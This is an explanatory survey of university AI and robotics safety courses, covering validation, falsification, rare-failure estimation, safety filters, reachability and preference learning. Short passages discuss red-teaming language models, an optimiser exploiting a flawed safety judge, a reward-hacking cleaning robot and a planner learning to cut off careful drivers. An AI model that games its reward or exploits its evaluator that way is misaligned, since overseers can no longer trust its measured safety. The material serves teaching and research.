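A student who scores below 70% on a quiz can write an explanation of the mistakes and earn back up to half the lost points, to a maximum of 70%. A score of 40% can become 70%, which is also the pass mark for students who take the course without a letter grade. The policy rewards learning from mistakes, but a quiz grade of 70% doesn't show whether the student understood the material at the time or worked it out afterwards. Stanford's school of education is studying these quizzes and reflections, which could show how much students gain from going back over their mistakes.

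Students can go further by taking a research course in which they write an original paper. Stanford accepts either AA 228 or CS221 as preparation, although hidden states, which are central to AA 228, are not among the main topics listed for CS221.

### Stating what must not happen

A system can choose the best action according to its model and still be unsafe, because the model may be wrong or the program may contain a mistake. Stanford's *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* teaches students to find such problems before people rely on the system. Stanford lists Katz as teaching it in winter 2025–26. According to the course description, students first learn to set up a validation problem, then use sampling to look for failures and estimate how often they happen, and finally study formal methods, which can prove that some failures are impossible.

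The textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), comes from the same group. A bookseller lists the electronic edition for 10 November 2026, but JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, had already described the book as a free download.

Students begin by turning a requirement such as "the car must not hit anyone" into something a computer can check. They use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. "The car is always more than one metre from every pedestrian" becomes □(d > 1), where d is the distance in metres and □ means "at every moment". The symbol ◇ means "at some moment", so □(c → ◇s) requires that whenever a pedestrian crosses (c), the car stops at that moment or later (s). This rule lets the car stop an hour later, so an engineer would add a time limit.

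A requirement can also be too easy to meet. A parked car satisfies a rule to keep its distance from other cars, so the engineer needs a second rule that the car eventually reaches its destination. Requirements are difficult to write for the same reason as rewards, because a system can satisfy either without doing what its designer intended.

Knowing only whether a simulation broke the rule gives testers little help in finding failures, so they also measure how close it came to doing so. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes this measure, called robustness. It is related to a model's robustness to unusual inputs, but here it is a number for one run. For □(d > 1), it is the smallest value of d − 1 during the run. If the distances are 8, 4, 1.5 and 3 metres, the robustness is 0.5. If the car's closest distance is 0.7 metres, the robustness is −0.3, which is negative because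 the car broke the rule.

### Searching for failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure (*falsification*), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Katz's first three assignments in winter 2026 followed this order. Students installed the software and learned falsification by 16 January, as Stanford's *Introduction to Falsification* sets out. Two weeks later they submitted Stanford's *Efficiently finding the most-likely failure*, for which they tested three systems.

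In falsification, the tester controls the disturbances, such as sensor errors and the pedestrian's movements. A program simulates one sequence of disturbances, measures the robustness, and then repeatedly changes the sequence to search for lower robustness. Researchers call the system a black box because the program needs only to run it and observe the result. Testers can use many general search methods, including those in an earlier textbook, *Algorithms for Optimization* (Kochenderfer and Wheeler, 2019).

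A program that looks only for low robustness may find failures that don't matter, such as one caused by a pedestrian crossing the road at 200 kilometres per hour. Testers therefore also want the failure to be probable. For practical use, Stanford AI Lab recommends minimising c(X) − λp(X), where X is the sequence of disturbances, c(X) measures how far the system is from failure, p(X) is the probability of the sequence and λ is the weight given to probability.

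The most likely failure may differ from the first one a tester imagines. Suppose the errors in four successive readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and a crash happens if they add up to 8. A single error of 8 would cause a crash, and so would four errors of 2. The four smaller errors are about 26 billion times as likely, because very large errors are so rare. An engineer who protected the car only against sudden spikes would miss the more likely failure.

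Corso's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), applied such methods to a rule-based driving program. The scenarios included a crosswalk with a pedestrian and a T-junction with several vehicles. These methods can show that a driving program fails, but they can't show that it never does, because the search may have missed some failures.

### Estimating rare failures

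Sooner or later, someone has to decide whether a known kind of failure is rare enough. The obvious method is to run many simulations and count. If the true failure probability is p, the relative standard error after n runs (the typical size of the error as a share of p) is

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np).

A relative error of 10% requires an np of 100, or about 100 failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs. If each run takes one second on one computer, the test lasts more than three years, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the system.

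Some industries need even lower failure rates. *Probabilistic Damage Tolerance Analysis Using Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (Ocampo, Crosby and colleagues, 2023) deals with aircraft structures whose chance of failing on a single flight may be one in ten million or less. Estimating that chance by simply counting failures would take at least a billion runs. Even with no failures, a tester needs about three million runs to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million.

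*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting for the change in frequency. The tester draws disturbances x from a new distribution q instead of the real one p, and multiplies each failure by the weight p(x)/q(x). A failure that is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality counts as one thousandth of a failure. The average over all runs still approaches the true failure probability as the number of runs grows, because the weights cancel the change in how often each failure appears.

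Suppose a car crashes if both of its sensors fail on a trip, and each fails independently with probability 0.001. The crash probability is one in a million. The tester makes each sensor fail half the time in simulation, so a quarter of the runs end in a crash, and each crash gets the weight (0.001 / 0.5)² = 0.000004. In 300 runs, the tester should see about 75 crashes. The estimate is then 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million, with a relative standard error of 10%. Simulating the sensors at their real failure rates would take about 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

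This works so well because the tester knows what causes the crash. Suppose black ice also causes a crash on one trip in a million, and the tester leaves ice at its natural rate. Ice will almost certainly not appear in 300 runs. The estimate will still be one in a million, half the true rate, and the calculated error will look small. The accuracy of importance sampling therefore depends on how thoroughly testers search for failures beforehand. Testers often let the program adjust q as it finds failures, but the program can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another.

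Katz's students had until 13 February to submit the Stanford assignment *Efficiently estimating the failure probability*, which again covered three systems. The order of the assignments makes sense, because the students had already searched for failures and could use what they found to choose where to sample.

### Proofs and monitoring

Traditional testing alone may not be enough for systems that rely on machine learning, according to Stanford's *AI Safety Webinar Registration*, the notice for a talk by Katz. Formal methods, by contrast, cover every run that a model of the system allows. In *reachability analysis*, engineers calculate all the states that a system could reach and check whether any of them is unsafe, as described in a University of Illinois lecture (2026). If the number of states is finite, a program can follow every path from the starting states, although there may be too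 many paths to do this in practice.

A car has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so engineers calculate with ranges. Suppose a car starts to brake 20 metres before a crossing. Its speed is between 9 and 10 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by between 4 and 6 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is v² / (2a), where v is the speed and a is the rate of slowing. It is shortest at 81 / 12 = 6.75 metres and longest at 100 / 8 = 12.5 metres. The car therefore always stops at least 7.5 metres before the crossing, which simulations alone could not establish because they can test only some of the infinitely many combinations of speed and braking.

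For more complicated systems, engineers usually can't calculate the reachable set exactly, so they calculate a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set has no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it has some, the system may still be safe, because it may never reach them. Careless calculation makes the set larger than necessary. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a program that treats the two x's as independent will report a range from −1 to 1. These errors can build up through the many steps of a neural network. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, write that existing tools are often too conservative or too slow for modern learning and planning.

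*Estimating the volume of a reachable set*, the last assignment in Katz's Stanford course, had students work on three systems and was due on 27 February. Her course description also includes model checking, in which a program examines a model's states to see whether a rule holds, and satisfiability, in which it searches for an assignment of values that would break the rule. If none exists, the program has proved the rule for that model.

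A proof holds only under the assumptions of its model. If ice reduces the car's braking to 2 metres per second every second, the car may need 25 metres to stop and will reach the crossing. Engineers can therefore add *runtime verification*, which *Automata based validation techniques* (2017) describes as checking a current execution against the specification. A monitor could compare the car's actual braking with the range assumed in the proof. But if it first detects the ice when the car brakes 20 metres from the crossing, the car can no longer stop in time. The monitor has to measure tyre grip earlier, while the car can still slow down. Robotics engineers connect such warnings to safety filters, which override unsafe actions.

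Students finished the course with their own project, working alone or in groups of up to four. According to Stanford's *Final Project* (winter 2026), the project counted for 35% of the grade and included a two-minute talk, a report of four to six pages and reviews of two other students' papers. The report had to include enough detail for a reader to reproduce the results. But of the fifteen points in the marking scheme, only one was for the quantitative analysis and results, while two were for handing the report in. The course required much more technical work than CS120, yet a student could still get a good mark for a clear report on a weak test.

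### Why language models are harder

Both courses start from a model of the world and a stated cost function or requirement. Building the model can take a lot of work. Stanford advised students to choose a system that already had a simulator, so that they wouldn't spend 90% of their time building one and 10% on validation. Engineers modeling a car or an aircraft can use physics and years of traffic records.

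When the system being tested is a language model, part of the decision model is known exactly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the system calculates the probability of each possible piece. But the tester doesn't know what people will write or what they will do with the answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 pieces. That number wouldn't matter much if testers knew which prompts were likely. They can sample past conversations, but people ask for different things when a new model can do more, and attackers deliberately look for untested prompts. A failure rate of one in a million in last month's conversations may therefore be a poor predictor of next month's rate. The problem grows when the model works as an agent, because the state then includes websites, files and other people's computers.

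Measuring harm is harder still. The distance between a car and a pedestrian means the same thing in every simulation, but the harm in a piece of text depends on who reads it and why. Instructions for giving a large dose of a drug can help a nurse and endanger someone else. Testers can ask another model to judge each answer, but when failures are rare, even a good judge can greatly overestimate how often they happen. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 answers, it flags about 101, only one of which is harmful. The measured failure rate is then about 100 times too high, and importance sampling can't correct this because the judge is counting harmless answers as failures.

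Searching for failures makes the problem worse, because a program that looks for answers with the lowest safety score will often find ones that the judge scores wrongly. The robot in the dust example similarly found a way to earn points without cleaning. Developers can infer an objective from people's choices, as researchers do in reward learning, but people also make mistakes and disagree. Formal proofs run into difficulty even earlier, because it is hard to turn "never give harmful advice" into a formula like □(d > 1).

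### What still carries over

These objections apply to the guarantees more than to the methods. Falsification needs only a system that the tester can run and some measure of failure, so red-teaming a language model is already a form of it. Searching for the most likely failures would improve red-teaming. A red team may find that both a strange string and an ordinary question make a model give dangerous instructions. Developers should usually fix the failure on the ordinary question first, because many more people will ask it. The strange string matters most if attackers are likely to find and share it.

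Rare events are sometimes easier to study in a language model than in a car. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model will reveal a particular ten-token password in reply to a given prompt. The model already calculates the probability of each token given the ones before it, so the tester can multiply these probabilities together. If each is 0.25, the answer is about one in a million, which would take 100 million samples to estimate by counting. If the model could express a secret in many different ways, the tester has to sample, but can use a second model that reveals secrets more often. The tester then weights each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, which can be calculated exactly.

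Formal methods are most promising where a model acts through other software. A rule such as "the agent never sends a payment before the user has approved it" concerns actions that a computer can record, and doesn't require anyone to define harmful language. Engineers can write the rule in temporal logic and check every payment before it goes out. They can also prove that the surrounding program never lets an unapproved payment through, whatever the language model does. The proof won't show that the user understood what they approved.

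An agent can also use the value of information to decide whether to ask before acting. Suppose an agent tidying a user's files is 95% sure that a file is a duplicate. If deleting a file the user needs would be 100 times as bad as interrupting to ask, deleting has an expected loss of 5 and asking has a loss of 1, so the agent should ask even though the file is probably a duplicate. These numbers are rough, but the decision stays the same unless the mistake is less than 20 times as bad as the interruption. Designers can often make such a comparison without exact figures.

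UCSB Plat, a course listing for UC Santa Barbara, describes a graduate engineering course in which students learn the principles of verification and testing and apply them to both computer hardware and the trustworthiness of large language models.

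## Robot autonomy and safe interactive robotics

Students in Stanford's robotics courses build a system themselves, while students in its validation course look for failures in a system that already has a simulator. *Principles of Robot Autonomy I* and *II* cover how a robot senses its surroundings, plans a route, moves and handles objects, and a graduate course covers robots that work among people. The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists all three robotics courses as in-depth safety courses, although none has a lecture with "safety" in its title. At Carnegie Mellon University, Andrea Bajcsy's seminar starts from the question of how to stop a robot before it does harm.

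### What students build at Stanford

Marco Pavone taught the undergraduate version of Stanford's *Principles of Robot Autonomy I* (2025) in autumn 2025. Groups of three or four met for two hours each Friday and gradually wrote all the software a mobile robot needs to navigate on its own. By the last sessions, the robot had to explore by repeatedly driving to the edge of the area it had already mapped. Each group then demonstrated its software and answered the instructors' questions about it.

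Homework counted for 40% of the grade, and Pavone graded it on completion rather than correctness. A student whose program didn't work could submit an explanation of what had probably gone wrong. Attendance at the Friday sessions counted for 16%, the midterm exam for 20%, the final demonstration for 16% and classmates' evaluations for 8%. A student with full marks for homework and attendance and half marks for everything else would score 78%, so a decent grade is weak evidence that the robot worked.

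Mac Schwager taught the graduate version of Stanford's *Principles of Robot Autonomy I* in the same term. According to its syllabus (2025), eight lab sessions made up 40% of the grade, five homeworks 20%, and two take-home exams 40%. In the labs, students first learned the Robot Operating System, a set of tools for connecting a robot's programs, and then made a small wheeled robot hold a heading, drive to a goal, detect objects and explore.

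Stanford's *Principles of Robot Autonomy II* requires the first course. From January to March 2025, it covered reinforcement learning, grasping, imitation and learning from human feedback. Students had three homeworks and three exams, and those who took the course for an extra unit also wrote a project report.

Unlike Stanford's, the University of Illinois' *Lectures* (2026) for a course on safe autonomy begin with three classes on safety, verification and reachability, before moving on to neural networks and cameras. The advantage of this order is that students already have a safety requirement in mind when they learn how a camera can mislead a robot.

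### The autonomy stack

Engineers call the chain of software from the sensors to the motors the *autonomy stack*. Its main parts are perception, localisation, planning and control, and each can cause an accident in its own way. Suppose a small delivery vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 15 metres away. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 metres to stop, which leaves 5 metres to spare.

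Perception turns readings from cameras and laser scanners into objects and distances. The vehicle covers a metre every tenth of a second, so if detection takes half a second, the vehicle travels the whole 5 metres in that time. Missing the obstacle is worse, since the planner can't avoid something that isn't on its map. Schwager's students learned RANSAC, which fits shapes to small, randomly chosen sets of readings and keeps the shape that matches the most other readings. This stops false readings from spoiling the result. But a thin pole also produces only a few readings, and a program that discards everything that doesn't fit the road surface may discard the pole.

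In localisation, the robot estimates where it is. Students use a *Kalman filter*, which combines uncertain measurements and gives the more precise ones more weight. Suppose the vehicle's wheel sensors and map put the obstacle 15 metres away, with a typical error of 2 metres, and its laser scanner puts it 13 metres away, with a typical error of 1 metre. The filter weights each measurement by one over its squared error, so the laser counts four times as much. The combined estimate is 13.4 metres, with a typical error of 0.9 metres. If that estimate were exact, the vehicle would stop 3.4 metres from the obstacle. A cautious designer would first subtract two typical errors from the estimate, which leaves 1.6 metres.

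A planner then looks for a route. One method in both versions of the course divides the map into a grid and searches for the shortest path. Another grows a tree of random movements until a branch reaches the goal. To avoid collisions, engineers can treat the robot as a point and enlarge every obstacle by the robot's radius. The shortest route often runs exactly along the edge of an enlarged obstacle, with no room for error.

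The controller has to keep the robot on that route, but no controller does so perfectly. If the robot can drift 20 centimetres from the route, the planner should enlarge the obstacles by another 20 centimetres. If the planner allows for only 10 centimetres of drift and the controller permits 20, each can pass its own tests and the robot can still hit a wall.

### Carnegie Mellon's seminar

Bajcsy has her students look for this kind of mismatch. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* (spring 2026), students had to say, for each research paper they summarised, what safety means in that work, whether it applies to one component or to the whole system, and what they liked about the work.

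The course has no exams. A group project by two to four students counts for 60% of the grade, split among a proposal, a midterm report and a final report with a talk. Three programming homeworks count for 25%, attendance for 10% and the paper summaries for 5%. For the project, students can pursue a research idea or review about 50 papers and identify what is missing from them. A student can therefore do well without working on a physical robot. The companion textbooks include *Algorithms for Validation*, the book used in Stanford's validation course.

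The course's 2025 edition, *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2025), reached safety filters in its third class and used them in much of what followed.

### States from which harm is still avoidable

A *safety filter* checks each command before it reaches the robot's motors and replaces any that would take the robot to a state from which it can no longer avoid harm. The original commands can come from a planner, a neural network or a person. According to Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, an ideal filter changes these commands as little as possible, so that the robot can still do its job.

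*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) begins with a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The plane dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An alarm is little use to an unconscious pilot, so a filter for that situation has to take over the controls while the plane can still pull up.

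The hardest part is finding the states from which a controller can still keep the system within its safety limits. Wabersich and colleagues use the example of an upside-down pendulum, a 2-kilogram weight on a one-metre rod with a motor at the base. The safety limits let it lean by up to 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, but the motor's maximum torque of 3 newton-metres can hold it against gravity only up to about 9 degrees. A pendulum at rest at 12 degrees is therefore within the limits, but the motor cannot stop it from falling past them.

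The filter therefore has to use a smaller set of states that the robot can always stay inside, called an *invariant* set. For the delivery vehicle, this set contains every combination of distance and speed with d ≥ v²/2a.

In the simplest filter, the robot follows the planner's commands until it reaches the edge of the set, then a backup controller takes over. Wabersich and colleagues tested this on the pendulum in simulation, with commands that pushed it as hard as possible one way and then the other for six seconds. The pendulum stayed within its limits, but the filter switched on and off so rapidly that the motor's commands jumped back and forth. The set it protected also covered only a small part of the allowed states. Reachability analysis can find a larger set, and control barrier functions can make the interventions smoother.

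### Reachability analysis

Students can validate a system by calculating forwards from its starting states to every state it might reach. Engineers design a filter by calculating backwards from failure. A program starts with the set of failure states and adds every state from which no command is sure to keep the robot out of the set at the next step. It repeats this until the set stops growing. The remaining states are safe, provided the robot always has a command available that keeps it out of the set and uses it when needed.

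The program also records how close the robot will come to failing. In her lecture on the subject, Bajcsy, in *Updating Safety Online*, defines the value of a state x over a period of time as

V(x) = max_u min_d min_t ℓ(x(t)),

where ℓ measures the distance from failure, u is the robot's way of choosing commands, d is a disturbance such as wind, and t is time. V is the smallest distance from failure if the robot does its best and the disturbance does its worst. If V is zero or less, the robot can't be sure of avoiding failure.

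For the delivery vehicle, the best strategy is to brake fully, so V = 15 − 10 = 5 metres. If a poor road surface could reduce the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance would be 12.5 metres and V would fall to 2.5 metres. A program calculates V in much the same way as the value of a Markov decision process, except that it takes the value at the worst moment instead of adding up rewards.

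V has a simple formula for the vehicle but not for most robots, so for those the program has to store V on a grid. With 100 grid points per quantity, a car described by two position coordinates, a speed and a heading needs 100 million entries, and a machine with six quantities needs a trillion. Consistent with this limit, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that engineers had applied the method to many small-scale systems over the previous decade.

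Computation speed matters too, because a robot in an unfamiliar building keeps discovering new obstacles. In Bajcsy's example, a full calculation took 51.7 seconds, long enough for a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second to travel over half a kilometre. Starting from the previous answer reduced the time to 12.5 seconds, and updating only the states affected by new observations reduced it to 0.9 seconds.

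The shortcut is cautious because any error from reusing the old answer makes the calculated safe set too small rather than too large. The program also treats unseen space as an obstacle until the sensors show that it is free. But the guarantee assumes that obstacles don't move and that the robot perceives everything in its field of view perfectly, so it would no longer hold if someone walked into the warehouse where the robot was working.

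### Control barrier functions

A filter that waits for the edge of the safe set brakes late and hard. With a *control barrier function*, engineers can make it brake earlier and more gently. They choose a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and limit how fast it may fall. For the vehicle, a good choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/2a.

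The filter enforces the rule

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number chosen by the designer. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If the rule always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

To turn the rule into a command, let u be the vehicle's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so

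dh/dt = −v − vu/a.

Substituting this into the rule and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

With d = 15 metres, v = 10 metres per second and a = 5 metres per second squared, h is 5 metres. If α is 1 per second, then u ≤ 5(5/10 − 1) = −2.5. The vehicle must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or harder, which is half its maximum. If the planner's command already brakes at least that hard, the filter does not change it.

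The table shows the limit at other distances, still at 10 metres per second.

| Distance d (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed, α = 1 (m/s²) | Highest acceleration allowed, α = 2 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | −4 | −3 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

With α = 1, the vehicle can no longer accelerate once it is within 20 metres. With α = 2, it can hold its speed until 15 metres, but then has to brake harder over a shorter distance. A larger α interferes less with the planner but leaves less room for measurement errors.

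In both columns, the rule never requires more than full braking as long as h isn't negative. This depends on a good choice of h. If the designer had used the distance alone, h = d, a vehicle 9 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10 metres per second would have a positive h even though it needs 10 metres to stop. A suitable h is much harder to find for a robot arm with many joints, and engineers may train a neural network to supply one. They then have to prove that the network is right. CMU's *Provably Safe Robotics*, a companion course from spring 2025, had one lecture on such neural certificates and another on certifying them.

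Predictive safety filters avoid the need to find such a function for the whole range of states. Before each command, the program searches for a short sequence of commands that keeps the robot within the limits and ends in a state already known to be safe. The robot carries out the first command, and the program searches again. If a later search fails, the robot can finish the previous sequence. The drawback is that the robot has to solve a planning problem at every step.

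### Robots among people

Unlike the obstacle in the braking example, people move, and what they do next depends partly on the robot. Stanford's list of safety courses includes Dorsa Sadigh's *Safe and Interactive Robotics*, which now appears to be called *Algorithms for Interactive Robotics* (CS 333). The CS 333 catalogue entry mentions planning safe strategies that people can trust, but it lists no scheduled classes, so it is unclear whether the course is currently running.

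Stanford's *Algorithms for Interactive Robotics* (2022) has the most detailed schedule. Student presentations and paper reviews made up 40% of the grade, a project another 40%, and quizzes and participation the rest. Two students presented each paper, one arguing for it and the other against. For the project, students could design a new algorithm or survey the literature.

A robot that avoided everywhere a person might go would hardly ever move in a busy corridor, because someone who walks at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 4.5 metres after three seconds. If the robot assumes that people will keep walking in roughly the same direction, it can move, but it may hit somebody who turns round. The slides for the University of Washington's *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy* point out that different stakeholders make different assumptions about what counts as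 reasonable behaviour, and a company that sells robots may well disagree with a person who walks beside one.

Bajcsy teaches a compromise in which the robot estimates how well its model of a person fits that person's behaviour. The filter guards against a narrow range of movements while the model fits, and widens that range when the model stops fitting. In an example with real traffic data, a car that prepared for the worst case abandoned a lane merge, while a car with the adjustable filter completed it. The method still takes some time to detect a change, so a driver who behaves normally until the last second can defeat it.

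Sadigh's reading list also covers cars that take account of their own effect on human drivers. A car might edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver there slows down. This tells it something useful about the driver, but a planner rewarded for speed could also learn to cut in front of careful drivers because they always brake. Such a planner would cause few collisions because the other drivers would avoid them.

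In *shared autonomy*, a person and a robot control the same machine. For example, somebody who can't use their hands might steer a robot arm with a simple joystick while the program guesses which object they want and helps with the movement. One method blends the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_person + λu_robot,

where λ is the program's share of the control. It can rise as the program becomes more confident about the person's goal.

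Blending can also combine two safe commands into a dangerous one. If the person steers left around a post and the program steers right, blending the two commands equally sends the machine straight into the post. Engineers can put a safety filter after the blend so that it checks the command the machine will carry out.

### Learning what people want

To help somebody, a robot needs to know what that person wants. Students in Sadigh's course started by studying how a robot can learn this from demonstrations. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the robot to copy what a person did in each situation. A robot that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake over 100 steps. That mistake can put it in a situation the person never demonstrated, where it has nothing to copy and may make more mistakes.

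In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program instead looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations, and the robot then plans its own actions using that reward. This can work in new situations if the reward is right. But several rewards usually explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who always stays far from the kerb may care about pedestrians or about the tyres.

People can also find a task difficult to demonstrate, especially with a complicated robot arm. It is often easier to watch two attempts and choose the better one. Programs that learn from such choices usually rely on the formula for people's preferences that came up in connection with CS120, known as the *logistic* formula:

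P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is now the person's unknown reward.

Suppose a robot can cross a room in 10 seconds and pass half a metre from a person (route A), or take 14 seconds and pass 1.5 metres away (route B). Its reward falls by 0.5 for each second and rises by w for each metre of clearance, so R(B) − R(A) = w − 2. The robot starts with equal probabilities for w = 1 and w = 4. The person chooses B, a choice with probability 0.27 if w is 1 and 0.88 if w is 4. The robot's probability that w is 4 therefore rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 77%.

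How much the robot learns depends on the question it asks. If route B had been both faster and farther from the person, both values of w would have predicted the same answer, and the robot would have learned very little. The robot also learns little by showing two routes that the person can hardly tell apart, because the answer will be close to random. In a guest lecture, Erdem Bıyık covered methods for choosing questions that are informative and easy to answer.

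A learned reward doesn't replace a safety filter. If w is 4, a metre of clearance is worth eight seconds, so the robot will pass a metre closer to somebody whenever this saves more than eight seconds. The formula also uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. If a person prefers a near miss to a collision, that doesn't show that they find near misses acceptable. Choices between pairs can rank the robot's options, but somebody still has to decide which options to forbid.

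### The same formula for language models

Developers who train language models on human feedback use this formula with two answers in place of the routes and a neural network's score in place of R. Training changes the network's parameters to lower the loss −ln P for the answer that the person preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the network scores that answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

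The robot's reward had two named terms, time and clearance, so an engineer could see that a metre of clearance was worth eight seconds and object to that trade-off. The network that scores a language model's answers has far too many parameters for anyone to read in this way, so developers have to test it to find out what it rewards.

Two alignment courses teach both applications. One is Scott Niekum's *AI Alignment* (2026) at UMass Amherst, whose description lists robotics, language models and self-driving cars as applications. In the spring, the course began with behaviour cloning and its limitations, moved on to several forms of inverse reinforcement learning, and reached human feedback in March. One class covered only models of human preference, of which the logistic formula is the standard example. Later classes covered mechanistic interpretability, red-teaming, deception and scalable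 oversight. The course is running again this autumn, for graduate students in computer science only.

Niekum lets students use generative AI for everything except the quizzes, so only the quizzes show what students know without its help. Niekum designed them to test basic knowledge, and they count for 20% of the grade. Written critiques of the readings and programming homework count for 20% each, and a final programming project, which has to make a new contribution and report results, counts for 40%.

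Daniel Brown taught a similar course, *Human-AI Alignment*, at the University of Utah in autumn 2023. According to the schedule, students programmed behaviour cloning for the first homework, inverse reinforcement learning for the second and learning from human feedback for the third. For the classes before the third homework, they read a paper on learning a robot's behaviour from human preferences and the paper on InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's rankings of its answers. The course then covered shared autonomy in mid-October, and spent one class each on ethics and existential risk near the end.

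According to the syllabus of the University of Utah's *Human-AI Alignment* (2023), paper discussions and the final project each counted for 30% of the grade, homework for 20%, and quizzes and a research proposal for 10% each. In the discussions, students took roles such as peer reviewer, "hacker" or someone from industry. Each homework assignment was meant to take about four hours, so students probably built small examples rather than anything close to a working language model.

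### Harms that are hard to measure

Safety filters work best when a designer can write down what counts as failure, such as zero distance to an obstacle. Bajcsy's course description gives the harder case of an area roped off with caution tape. The robot should stay out even though it could drive through the tape without hitting anything that matters.

*Updating Robot Safety Representations* (2024), a reading on the 2025 schedule, describes a way to add such rules while the robot is running. A person states a restriction in ordinary language, and the program turns it into a forbidden region and recalculates the safe set, reusing the previous result to save time. The filter then treats the region like a wall and intervenes only if the robot is about to enter it. The method worked in simulations and on a physical robot.

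The reachability calculation is as strict as before, but it now depends on a model to interpret the sentence and find the tape. If the model finds the tape in 98 cases out of 100, the filter will protect the wrong region, or none, in the other two. The same problem arises if the robot's sensors miss a wall, though engineers have much more experience building systems that measure distances than systems that interpret instructions.

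*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* presents a large benchmark for measuring how well models understand this kind of safety, based on hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. The best alignment rate was 84.3%, so responses in almost one case in six were not aligned. Because the score is an average over the benchmark's cases, it puts no limit on how badly a robot could behave in any one of them.

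Some failures are easy to see but almost impossible to describe in terms of positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up an open bag of sweets and might spill them. Nobody has a convenient formula for how the sweets slide around, so the researchers trained a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. It compresses the camera images into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent state.

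The researchers collected 1,300 recordings of the robot handling the bag. In 1,000 of them it moved at random, and the rest were split equally between safe and unsafe demonstrations. They labelled the spills by hand and trained a classifier to recognise them in the latent state. The program then estimated V using reinforcement learning inside the world model rather than a grid, which would be impossibly large because the latent state has hundreds of numbers. When a person steered the real robot, the filter allowed a safe grasp, slowed a sliding movement and stopped the robot from lifting the bag in a way that would have spilled its contents.

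The filter has the same structure as the one for the delivery vehicle but lacks its guarantee. An engineer can measure the vehicle's distance, speed and brakes, and check each against the assumptions of the proof. In the bag experiment, neural networks supply the state, the prediction, the definition of failure and the value V, and any of these can be wrong. The filter failed when the camera couldn't see the opening of the bag, and when the bag contained peanut M&M's, which moved differently from the sweets in the training data.

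The latent version also averages over the outcomes that the world model predicts, whereas Bajcsy's formula for V assumes that disturbances do as much damage as possible. Suppose an action leads to a state with V = 1 nine times in ten and to a state with V = −1 one time in ten. The average is 0.8, so the latent filter allows the action, but a worst-case filter would use −1 and forbid it.

The remaining option is statistical evidence, which Bajcsy's students studied in the second half of the 2025 course. In a guest lecture, Anushri Dixit of the University of California, Los Angeles, covered *conformal prediction*, a way to set an alarm with a known error rate. Suppose a program gives each situation a danger score, and engineers have collected 99 situations that led to a spill. They set the alarm to go off at the fifth-lowest of those 99 scores or above. The chance that the alarm misses the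 next dangerous situation is then at most 5 in 100. This holds even if the scores are poor, but the alarm will then go off constantly in safe situations too. The 5% limit also holds only if the new situation comes from the same source as the other 99, so it would not cover a bag of peanut M&M's.

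## AI ethics courses

AI ethics is the study of which uses and effects of AI are right, fair or just, and who is responsible for them. It covers questions such as whether a company should give a person's job to a robot, and who should pay if the robot hurts a passer-by. A robot can't learn the answers from that person's choices, though it can learn from them how close it may pass without bothering the person. Some universities teach AI ethics in separate, *stand-alone* courses, while others use *embedded ethics*, which puts ethics sessions inside technical courses.

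### What the courses cover

In 2020, bias was the most common topic in American AI ethics courses. Garrett, Beard and Fiesler analysed 31 stand-alone courses from 22 American universities and 20 technical courses from 12 in *More Than “If Time Allows”* (2020). Two researchers listed the topics in the syllabi, marked which ones each course covered, and discussed their disagreements. Bias appeared in 87% of the stand-alone courses, automation and robots in 71%, and law and policy in 55%. Only two courses listed traditional ethical theories such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall consequences. Most of the courses with a published reading list assigned news articles.

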